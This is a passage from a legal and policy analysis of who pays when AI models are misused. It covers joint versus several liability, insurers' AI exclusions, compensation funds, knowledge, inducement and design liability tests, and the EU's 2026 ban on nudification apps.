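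Hosts matter more to victims when the developer is abroad. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reported in October 2026 that Chinese companies had become the default suppliers of open models, and proposed a legal safe harbor to encourage American ones. A Chinese developer may be as hard for an American court to reach as a foreign hacker. The AI LEAD Act could make an American host liable for such a developer's mistakes. It would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, though this does not guarantee that they will pay.

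Making the host pay for the developer's mistakes would give the host a reason to examine a model before offering it. But a company that only rents out computers usually can't see which models its customers install and run, or what they ask them. The catastrophe bill exempts such companies separately.

A misuser who loses his account with a host can still download the same weights, but he may not be able to run them, because the most powerful open models need expensive equipment. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best AI systems within about a year. A misuser with only a home computer could therefore be left with a much weaker model, and a victim could rely on that difference to show that closing the misuser's account would have mattered.

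## Whether the money reaches the victim: shares, insurance and the provider's own limits

A jury that finds a provider careless usually also divides responsibility among everyone who contributed to the harm. How much the victim collects then depends partly on state law, which determines who bears the share of a person who cannot pay.

Suppose a man uses a model to carry out an attack that does $10 million of harm to one victim. He has $50,000. The jury finds the provider was careless too, and assigns 70 percent of the responsibility to the attacker and 30 percent to the provider. Under several liability, the provider owes $3 million and the victim collects $3.05 million in all. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $10 million from the provider. The provider can then ask the attacker for his $7 million, but it will get $50,000 at most.

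### Who bears the missing share

Common-law courts traditionally held all the wrongdoers jointly and severally liable for an injury that nobody could divide between them. The rule could be hard on a defendant who was barely at fault. In *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987), a jury found Disney 1 percent responsible for a visitor's injury on one of its rides, and Florida's Supreme Court let her collect 86 percent of her damages from the company. Cases like this helped persuade legislatures, mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s, to limit the rule or abolish it. The results in the example now vary by state:

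| Rule | Provider owes | Victim collects |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability (Utah) | $3 million | $3.05 million |
| Several liability unless the defendant's share exceeds 50 percent (Texas) | $3 million | $3.05 million |
| Joint liability for economic losses only (California), if $4 million of the harm is medical bills and lost earnings | $5.8 million | $5.85 million |
| Full joint and several liability | up to $10 million | $10 million |

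The California rule matters most for the pending lawsuits, because the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs sued in California. A provider there can owe all the economic losses, but only its own percentage of the damages for pain and grief. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California appeals court applied this rule to a bar whose customer was attacked in the parking lot. The jury found the attacker 75 percent responsible and the bar 20 percent, so the bar owed only 20 percent of the damages for pain. If OpenAI moves its cases to British Columbia, it will benefit from Canada's cap on such damages, but when the victim was blameless, courts there generally keep joint and several liability, which makes each defendant liable for the full award.

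Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third)*'s volume on apportionment, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The provider in the example would therefore owe 30 + 70 = 100 percent. The rule exists because the attack was the very danger the provider should have guarded against. If the attacker's guilt reduced what the provider owed, the provider's duty would be weaker for more serious attacks.

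Section 14 makes a careless defendant liable for the attacker's share as well as its own, but not for another careless defendant's share. Suppose the jury had assigned 70 percent to the attacker, 20 percent to the provider and 10 percent to a shop that carelessly sold him a gun. In a state that otherwise uses several liability, the provider would owe up to 90 percent and the shop up to 80 percent, though the victim could collect no more than $10 million in total.

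The rule also does not apply when the misuser was merely careless. A company with lax safeguards could then owe the full $10 million if its customer meant to do harm, but only its own percentage if the customer was careless. That seems odd, because the company did the same thing in both cases. But simply dividing the damages according to fault could make the provider owe less when the harm was deliberate. If a jury assigned 40 percent of the fault to a careless misuser and 70 percent to a deliberate one, the provider would owe $6 million in the first case and $3 million in the second.

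### How states have departed from section 14

Some states follow similar reasoning. In *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), a psychiatric patient attacked a nurse. Tennessee's Supreme Court refused to let the patient's intentional act reduce the psychiatrist's liability, because the psychiatrist's carelessness had created a foreseeable risk of such an attack. The decision would help a plaintiff who argued that a provider had ignored warnings about a violent user.

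Other states let the careless defendant deduct the intentional wrongdoer's share. In *Slack v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2000), an insurer sent a policyholder to a doctor who had previously been accused of sexual assault, and he assaulted her. The Colorado Supreme Court held, with three justices dissenting, that the insurer did not have to pay the 60 percent that the jury had assigned to the doctor. In 2015, in a suit over the careless hiring and supervision of employees, the Utah Supreme Court likewise held that "fault" in the state's apportionment statute includes intentional wrongs.

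Washington tries to separate the harm instead of the fault. Under the Washington Supreme Court's *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations* (2003), courts first subtract the damages caused by intentional acts, and negligent defendants are jointly liable only for the rest. A court can do this when a swindler stole some of a client's money and an incompetent lawyer lost the remainder, but it is much harder when the entire injury is one gunshot wound.

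The percentage shares do not measure causation, although judges who favor deducting the wrongdoer's share often say that a defendant should pay only for the harm it caused. In *Hutcherson v. City of Phoenix* (1998), a woman called the emergency line because her former boyfriend had threatened to kill her and was on his way. The operator gave the call a low priority, for which the police took 32 minutes on average to arrive. The man killed her and her new boyfriend 22 minutes later. A higher priority would have brought the police within 13 minutes. Both victims would have lived if the operator had classified the call correctly or the killer had changed his mind, so the operator and the killer each caused all of the harm.

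The percentages reflect a jury's judgment about blame, and juries differ widely. The *Hutcherson* jury assigned 25 percent to the murderer, while a Hawaii jury assigned 92 percent to the murderer in a case about security at an apartment building. If the jury in the $10 million example put 25 percent on the attacker, the provider would owe $7.5 million under several liability. At 92 percent, it would owe $0.8 million.

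Several liability is especially hard on victims of anonymous attackers. Some states let the jury assign a share of the fault to someone who is not a party to the case or has not even been identified. A provider sued over a hack can then blame an unknown hacker, and the victim has no prospect of collecting whatever share the jury assigns to the hacker.

### The Texas beer case

The clearest judicial argument about who should bear the loss when a customer cannot pay comes from the Texas Supreme Court's *F.F.P. Operating Partners, L.P. v. Duenez* (2007). In July 1997, Roberto Ruiz drank a case and a half of beer, then bought a twelve-pack at a convenience store. About a mile and a half from the store, he hit the Duenez family's car head-on, injuring all five of them. Nine-year-old Ashley suffered brain damage that left her needing round-the-clock care for life.

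Ruiz went to prison. The family dropped their claim against him and went to trial against the store alone. The jury found that Ruiz had been obviously drunk when he bought the beer, and awarded $35 million. The trial judge had not let the jury divide responsibility between Ruiz and the store, so the store owed the full amount.

The justices decided the case twice. In 2004 they ruled 5 to 4 for the family. The majority held that a jury should divide responsibility, but that a store that illegally serves a drunk must pay both shares and then seek repayment from him. They reasoned that the legislature had not meant an innocent victim to bear the risk that the drunk could not pay. The store asked for a rehearing, and three of those five justices left the court before it took place. The court then ruled 7 to 2 for the store and ordered a new trial, holding that a store pays only its own share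 unless that share exceeds 50 percent.

The majority relied mainly on the wording of the two statutes. It also distinguished a store from an employer, because a store has no control over a customer who drives away. Justice Harriet O'Neill replied in dissent (2007) that the dram shop statute refers to sellers' liability "for the actions of their customers", and that ignoring those words weakens the deterrent. By then, Ashley and her parents had settled, and only her brothers' claims remained.

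A host has somewhat more control over its users than the store had over Ruiz, but a Texas court would still start from the apportionment statute. Because of the 50 percent line, a single percentage point in the jury's finding could also double what the provider owes. In the $10 million example, a provider found 50 percent responsible owes $5 million, and one found 51 percent responsible owes $10 million.

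When the attacker cannot pay, several liability reduces both the victim's recovery and the provider's incentive to take care. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $500 million disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The provider should adopt it, because it prevents 0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million of expected harm. But a provider that expects to pay only 30 percent of the damages, however rich it is, saves just $0.75 million by adopting it, which is less than the safeguard costs.

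### When the provider cannot pay either

Joint and several liability helps the victim only if the provider can pay. Hay and Spier assumed that manufacturers have "deep pockets", and their case for residual liability depends on that assumption. A firm with $100 million in assets can lose only $100 million in the $500 million disaster. The same $2 million safeguard is worth 0.005 × $100 million = $0.5 million to that firm, so it leaves the safeguard out. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $400 million in assets.

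For the richest developers, insolvency can also distort the choice of how to release a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion under the first and $5 trillion under the second. The second is also more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable and more dangerous release. Negligence gives it some reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then find it not liable.

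The size of that incentive depends on how likely a jury would be to excuse the developer. Suppose the developer has $800 billion, so a 1 percent chance of ruin costs it $8 billion in expectation. If the safer release gives it a 20 percent chance of escaping liability, that chance is worth $1.6 billion. The developer will still choose the dangerous release if it earns over $1.6 billion more. Jurors may be unwilling to excuse anyone after a trillion-dollar disaster, which would shrink the incentive further.

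Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its executives that thorough testing will help protect the company from bankruptcy. Strict liability removes that argument and leaves more of the decision to businesspeople and programmers, who may worry less about such risks. This is plausible, but it concerns only prevention. If the $5 trillion disaster happened, an $800 billion developer could pay at most 16 cents on the dollar, and under negligence a careful developer would owe the victims nothing.

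### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to have enough money before they release a model. Shavell's 2005 paper compared such minimum asset requirements with compulsory liability insurance. Asset requirements shut out some firms whose activity is worthwhile, so the minimum should usually be lower than the possible harm.

In the safeguard example, a $400 million minimum is enough to make the firm adopt the safeguard, although the disaster would cost $500 million. The safeguard costs $2 million and leaves $2.5 million of expected harm, so the release costs society $4.5 million. If the release is worth $8 million, a rule that excludes the $100 million firm still costs society $3.5 million in lost net benefit.

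Compulsory insurance lets the small firm stay in business, because it has to pay only the premium. It also gives the firm a reason to be careful if the insurer can check for the safeguard. The insurer would then charge about $5 million to cover the disaster without the safeguard and $2.5 million with it, so the firm would spend $2 million on the safeguard to save $2.5 million in premiums. If the insurer cannot check, it has to charge the same either way, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, so more people may be harmed, even though they would be compensated.

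An insurer could inspect an AI developer's test results and monitoring, as a fire insurer inspects sprinklers, but it would have few past claims from which to estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk. Even Weil, who wants insurance requirements to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, treats them as a complement to liability. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) lists them among the rules that a federal law could coordinate with liability.

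### What insurers are willing to cover

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it, and they have been withdrawing from AI risks. For January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk issued optional forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which many businesses buy to cover injuries to outsiders. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code, which includes ordinary chatbots (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). In *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), Jones Day expected insurers to adopt the exclusions widely because the industry relies so heavily on Verisk's standard forms.

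Carrier Management reported that the insurer Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion applies to policies covering directors and officers, professional errors, and people who manage other people's money. S&P Global listed Berkley, AIG and Great American among the large insurers that had asked regulators to let them limit claims arising from AI.

Insurers are retreating from AI risk unevenly. In September 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market in which most policies did not mention AI, leaving room for disputes over claims. Some insurers may charge more for the risk instead of excluding it, and a start-up called Testudo has entered the market to insure it. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies.

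These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, so they can make careless misusers judgment-proof. Suppose the misuser in the $10 million example was a small company that caused the harm by accident and had $50,000 in assets and a $1 million liability policy. Under several liability, the victim would collect $4.05 million, or $3.05 million if the policy excludes generative AI.

The largest developers have trouble buying enough cover too. Insurance Journal (2025), relaying the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter thought the amount was much lower. If each of the 37 Tumbler Ridge claims were worth $10 million, they would total $370 million. OpenAI had also raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which reported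 that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' funds to settle lawsuits.

Paying claims this way, called *self-insurance*, is adequate for individual deaths. It is less reliable for a catastrophe, because a developer spends much of what it raises on computers and staff, and investors could be frightened away just when victims need the money. In its October 2026 filing for a public sale of shares, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). It also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

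### Compensation funds

Congress dealt with uninsurable harm in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large nuclear reactor must buy as much private liability insurance as the market offers, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all such operators must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The operators' liability is capped at the total of the insurance and the contributions, about $16 billion, and Congress decides whether to provide more. No accident has yet required these contributions.

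The pooled layer gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. If five AI developers each promised to contribute $2 billion after a disaster, $10 billion would be available, and each would want to know how carefully the others tested their models. But a pool is easier to arrange for American reactors, which are few, large and licensed, so the government knows who must contribute. A developer abroad that publishes its weights would be hard to bring into the pool.

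The federal vaccine program, which dates from 1986, suits smaller and more frequent injuries. Its tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Before suing the manufacturer, an injured person must file a claim with the government, which does not require proof that anybody was careless. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who wrote that shielding manufacturers from liability "revitalized the vaccine marketplace" and also found that many claims took far longer to resolve than Congress had intended.

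A similar tax of $1 a year on 500 million chatbot users would raise $500 million, enough for fifty awards of $10 million. Like the flat tax in Hay and Spier's analysis, this tax would give providers no reason to make their models safer. The fund could give them one by paying victims and then suing careless providers. Under several liability, the fund, rather than the victim, would then bear the misuser's unpaid share. Freely published models are harder to tax because nobody pays for them, though a legislature could tax the computing that developers use for training.

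A more basic difficulty is deciding who should be eligible for compensation. A person shot by a chatbot user has the same injuries and needs as a person shot by anyone else. Ramakrishnan doubts that a public compensation scheme should be limited to injuries caused by AI, and thinks it would belong in a much broader set of economic reforms. For ordinary violence, this is a strong argument for more generous funds for all crime victims. It is weaker for a disaster that only a very capable model made possible, because the industry that created the risk can reasonably pay for it in advance.

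### Large laboratories and small publishers

A large laboratory can pay the damages for most deaths and injuries, so whether the victim is compensated depends far more on how the law divides liability than on the laboratory's finances. Holding a careless laboratory jointly liable with the user would compensate the victim without threatening the company. Insurance requirements and pooled funds become important only when the harm is so great that it might bankrupt even a large laboratory.

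By contrast, if a volunteer who publishes a small model has $50,000, the victim in the example collects at most $100,000 from him and the attacker together, whatever the rule on shares. Requiring the volunteer to buy a $10 million policy might stop him from publishing, and would bring little benefit if his model can do little harm.

The danger arises when a developer with little money releases a very capable model, for example when a start-up retrains a powerful published model and gives away the result. Exempting small companies from financial requirements would therefore exempt some of the developers that most need them. A large company might also exploit the exemption by publishing through a subsidiary with few assets, since courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

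A requirement based on what a model can do and the harm its release could cause would avoid much of this problem. The volunteer with a weak model would need no insurance, while the start-up would need a policy or a richer partner. The requirement would have to be enforced before release, because a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published and, if bankrupt, cannot pay for the harm the model does.

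## Which tests suit closed and open releases

Rules on shares and insurance matter only after a court has found the provider liable. Older law suggests three tests for liability: the knowledge test from cases on bars, the inducement test from cases on file sharing, and a *design test*, under which the provider is liable if it did not adopt a reasonable safer design or manner of release that was available.

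### What a court would have to find out

A court applying a knowledge test to a hosted model could work through four questions.

1. Had staff, software or an outsider flagged this user before the harm? Account logs, reviewers' notes and emails would answer this. A warning like Janet Delana's call to the gun shop is stronger evidence than a software alert that no employee opened.
2. Did the signs meet a stated threshold? The plaintiff would need the written policy in force at the time, and records of how the company treated similar users. A company could protect itself by setting its threshold very high, so a jury should be free to find the threshold itself careless.
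3. What did the company do next? Refusing a request, closing an account, keeping the same person from opening another and calling the police are separate steps, and a company may take one and neglect the rest.
4. Did the company avoid looking? Budgets for reviewers, decisions to delete logs and the practice of competitors would all be relevant, as would a message like the one in which a Napster founder wrote of staying ignorant of users' names.

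Under a design test, the court has to compare the release with a safer one that was possible at the time. Suppose a developer finds in its own tests that its model could help a novice poison a town's water. Publishing the model unchanged carries a 2 percent chance of an attack that does $1 billion of harm, or $20 million of expected harm. Retraining it without the dangerous material would cost $4 million and deprive legitimate engineers of help worth $3 million, but it would cut the chance of an attack to 0.5 percent. A careful developer would retrain the model, because that prevents $15 million of expected harm at a total cost of $7 million.

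The evidence for these figures would come from the developer's tests, its engineers' estimates, the safeguards other companies used, and complaints from lawful users whom similar safeguards had refused. The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill on product liability for AI, would require the plaintiff to show that a safer design was possible "at the time of sale or distribution". For published weights, that is the day of publication. For a hosted model that changes every few weeks, the sensible date is the day the misuser got the help he needed.

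Inducement can be shown with the simplest evidence, which includes advertisements, tutorials, menus, the search terms a company pays to appear under, and executives' messages to one another. A court would look for promotion of the harmful use or a product with hardly any other use. It could also consider the share of the company's income from that use, though under *Grokster* income alone is not enough.

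### Five cases

The three tests give different results in these five cases. In all of them, the misuser cannot pay.

- **Flagged user.** Staff at a hosted service review a user's violent messages and let him carry on. He uses the service to plan a shooting and wounds a stranger.
- **Unflagged user.** Another user of the service commits the same crime, but he asked only ordinary questions about guns and buildings.
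- **Published model.** The developer in the example above publishes its model without retraining it, and somebody uses the model to poison a town's water.
- **Fraud kit.** A stranger retrains a published model to write convincing scam messages and sells the result to swindlers.
- **Undressing app.** A website turns an ordinary photograph of a woman into a realistic nude, and a former classmate of hers circulates it.

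The table applies five older rules to these cases by analogy and lists who would have to pay besides the misuser. "Dram shop" means New Jersey's rule for bars, and "gun law" means the 2005 Act with its exceptions.

| Case | Dram shop | Negligent entrustment | Gun law | *Cox* | Residual liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged user | Host | Host, if a service counts as a thing supplied | Host, under the exception for entrustment | Nobody | Host |
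| Unflagged user | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Host |
| Published model | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless the developer knowingly broke a law on publishing models | Nobody | Developer |
| Fraud kit | Probably nobody, because the victims lost only money | Nobody, because the harm is not physical | Kit seller, if he knowingly broke a law on selling such tools | Kit seller | Kit seller, and perhaps the original developer |
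| Undressing app | Probably nobody, because the harm is mainly emotional | Nobody, because the harm is not physical | App operator, if it knowingly broke a law on such apps | App operator | App operator, and perhaps the model's developer |

The table does not show how much each company would pay. If the flagged user caused $10 million of harm and could pay only $50,000, the host would owe $9.95 million under residual liability. Under the dram shop rule, it might owe $3 million or the full $10 million, depending on how the state divides damages.

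### Where each test fits

The dram shop and entrustment columns list a supplier only for the flagged user. Both rules assume that the supplier deals with this customer and can refuse him. A host can refuse him every time he sends a request, whether it runs its own model or somebody else's. A developer that sells other businesses access to its model may never deal with the people who use their products, but it can cut off a business if it learns that the business is running a scam.

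A knowledge test is much less useful against a developer that publishes its weights. The developer in the water case knew what its model could do but not who would misuse it, and courts seldom treat general knowledge of danger as knowledge of a dangerous customer. Under a design test, the developer's test results are the plaintiff's best evidence. They prove that the developer could foresee the attack and help a jury estimate how much harm a safer release would have prevented.

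Of the rules in the table, only residual liability makes the water developer pay, and courts have not adopted it for products like these, so without a design test the poisoned townspeople would normally recover nothing. A design test could also help the victim of the unflagged user, if a reasonable safeguard would have connected the user's separate questions and recognized a plan. If no such safeguard existed, the provider was careful and the victim bears the loss.

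A design claim against the original developer in the fraud case would be weak. It may be feasible to leave water-system attacks out of a model's training, but a model that can write a persuasive business letter can also write a persuasive scam. The victims also lost only money, and negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. That might help people whom a model deceived in conversation, but it would be harder to apply to a model that drafted one email for a swindler to send.

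The inducement test works the same way for hosted and published models, because the evidence is what the seller said and built. Under *Cox*'s reasoning, the kit seller is liable whether his customers download the altered model or log in to use it. But most companies whose models people misuse have forbidden the misuse, so the test applies to few of them. The sellers it does apply to are often as hard to collect from as their customers. For example, a man who sells fraud kits under a false name on a criminal forum is probably judgment-proof.

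### Europe's ban on undressing apps

Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has banned apps like the one in the last case. The ban is an amendment to the EU's AI Act. Its text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule by putting such a system on the market in either of two situations:

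- making this material is the system's intended purpose;
- the system's design makes this material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A user breaks the rule only if he uses the system for the purpose of making such material.

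European legislators thus put all three tests into one rule. The intended-purpose clause is close to inducement, the second clause is a design test, and the duty to correct reported misuse depends on what the provider has learned. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also adjusts that duty to how much control the provider keeps. A company that runs its system through a website may have to follow up and report misuse. A developer that releases its system as open source need only take corrective steps that are reasonable given how it distributed the system.

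An undressing site can operate lawfully if everyone it depicts has consented. The preamble says that such a system should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an audit for the publication Indicator, found that sites relied mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings, which the person uploading the photograph answers. The audit tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected the picture for its content, eight started undressing it without payment, and six produced a nude for free. Because the picture showed no real person, the test does not prove that the sites broke the ban, but it does suggest that they checked very little.

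Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy on the day the EU's ban took effect. The ten drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The only one that seemed to have closed was under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026). One day is too early to judge a ban, but the pattern matches an earlier warning from researchers at a German think tank that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that about one in six of the women appeared in, or were associated with, sexual deepfakes.

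The penalty has little force against sites like these. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. For small companies, the AI Act uses whichever figure is lower, so a site with a turnover of €1 million faces at most €70,000. The fine also goes to the state, not to the woman in the photograph. She can complain to the authorities or go to court, and the ban doesn't affect any privacy claims she has under national law. But if she wins a judgment against an offshore site, she may be unable to collect the money.

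The companies that could pay her are further back in the supply chain. Mantzarlis found that the sites depended on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that at least two sent photographs to a model they labeled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nothing suggests that Alibaba promoted this use, so it would not be liable under an inducement test. It might be liable under a design test if the model, as published, undresses people on request and a reasonable change would have prevented that. The audit does not show whether the sites had retrained the model before using it.

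It is unclear whether the ban itself reaches a developer like Alibaba. The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but the exemption does not cover prohibited practices, according to *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. But the Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, and a file of weights with no interface may be only a model. The site that adds the interface would then be the provider. A developer could also argue that its model needs significant modification before it will generate undressed images of people. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to expressly cover misuse of open-weight models.

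Before the EU adopted the ban, *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, raised the main objection to a broad version. It argued that nobody can guarantee users will never get around a safeguard, so making providers liable for every conceivable use of their products would be a serious problem. The final text meets much of this objection by requiring only reasonable and adequate safeguards. But Article 5 says these safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble accepts measures that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of producing it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027. A clear choice between these two standards would help providers of general image models more than anything else in the guidelines.

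### How each test fails on its own

A court that used only a knowledge test could push companies toward publishing their models. Suppose a company earns $20 million a year more by hosting its model than by publishing it, but expects to pay $25 million a year to the victims of hosted users it should have stopped. If it published the model, it would not know who was using it, so it would pay nothing. Publishing would therefore be more profitable by $5 million a year, even if misuse doubled and nobody could withdraw the model.

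The largest companies earn so much from hosted models that liability on this scale would not change their decision to host. A smaller developer with little income from its service is more likely to publish its model to avoid that liability. Adding a design test removes much of this distortion, because the company would then have to justify the decision to publish as well.

The design test is also difficult to apply, especially when the only safer option is not to publish the weights. Suppose engineers need certain knowledge to protect a water supply, but the same knowledge could help someone poison it, so the developer cannot leave it out of the model. Suppose also that hosting the model instead would cut the expected harm from $20 million to $2 million. A careful developer would then publish only if the public gains more than $18 million from having the weights.

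Jurors would have to put a value on future research, products that startups might build, and the privacy of everyone who runs the model at home. The justices who decided *Sony* could not have known how large the market for rented films would become, and a jury would be no better at predicting what people will do with a general-purpose model. Jurors would also make their estimate after hearing from the people the attack had poisoned.

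A judge could avoid this by requiring plaintiffs to name a specific change to the model and refusing to treat "do not publish" as one. But that would protect the developers of models that nobody can make safer. As a compromise, the AI LEAD Act would let a plaintiff win without proposing an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". Jurors would then judge a whole model only in extreme cases. Victims of a model that falls just short of that standard would still need to identify a safer version.

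An inducement test fails in the opposite way, because a company that writes a sensible usage policy and does not advertise harmful uses will almost never be liable, even if it left out a cheap safeguard.

### Proposals that combine tests

The AI LEAD Act would apply a design test to developers and hold liable anyone who intentionally misuses the system. It has no separate rule for flagged users, but a victim of one could argue that a reasonable design would have sent the user's messages to a reviewer. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability under it.

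Some proposals reward developers for testing or reporting. They differ mainly in how much protection the developer gets in return:

- Under the AI LEAD Act, complying with a safety regulation counts in the developer's favor, but a jury can still find the product defective. Breaking the regulation makes the product automatically defective with respect to the risks that the regulation addresses.
- The amended version of California's SB 813, before it became law, would have given certified developers a rebuttable presumption of care.
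- Dean Ball's plan and Illinois's SB 3444 would go furthest, with immunity for all but the worst conduct, though the Illinois bill covers only the largest disasters.

van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may let compliance block tort claims, but advise caution. Regulators may fall behind a fast-moving technology, whereas a court can judge each case on the facts after the harm. Companies may also find it easier to influence one agency than courts in many states. Ordinarily, judges treat compliance with safety rules as necessary but not sufficient, which is close to the AI LEAD Act's position. Van der Merwe and colleagues would nevertheless choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one, partly because no company can pay for a harm larger than its assets.

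The best argument for a safe harbor is Ramakrishnan's warning that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. In the water example, the victims would have had much less evidence if the developer had never run the test. Protecting developers that test would remove that reason to avoid testing.

But a safe harbor that rewards testing alone would protect the developer in the published-model case, who ran the test, saw the danger and released the model unchanged. Protection should therefore depend on how the developer responded to the result, but then a court has to decide whether that response was reasonable, which is the question the safe harbor was meant to avoid. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation under which government bodies or neutral outside experts make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

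A safe harbor for reporting would suit hosted services. American law already shields companies from most lawsuits over their reports of child sexual abuse material, unless they act with malice or recklessness. Congress could give similar protection to a company that reports a violent user under a published policy. But companies would then report more harmless people by mistake, because a violent conversation is much easier to misread than a known illegal picture. A harmless user who lost his job after a police visit would have no claim against the company.

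Outside testers also need protection. Mantzarlis argues that regulators cannot enforce the European ban unless they can see how undressing sites process photographs, or can lawfully test the sites with real images donated for the purpose. For child sexual abuse material, the preamble already allows compliance tests where national law permits them.

Shultz and colleagues propose that the app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars that undressing sites depend on should have a duty to check whom they serve, backed by liability for "failure to prevent" the abuse. British law uses this form of liability for bribery. If someone pays a bribe on a company's behalf, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to stop bribery.

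Victims would benefit because the company would have to prove that it took care, and would usually be solvent. The objection, which also defeated the record companies in *Cox*, is that a payment firm or registrar serves millions of customers and cannot easily tell an undressing site from a lawful one, so it may drop anyone who looks risky, including artists and sex educators. Limiting the duty to sites that a regulator or court has already named would reduce that danger, but operators can move to a new domain within hours.
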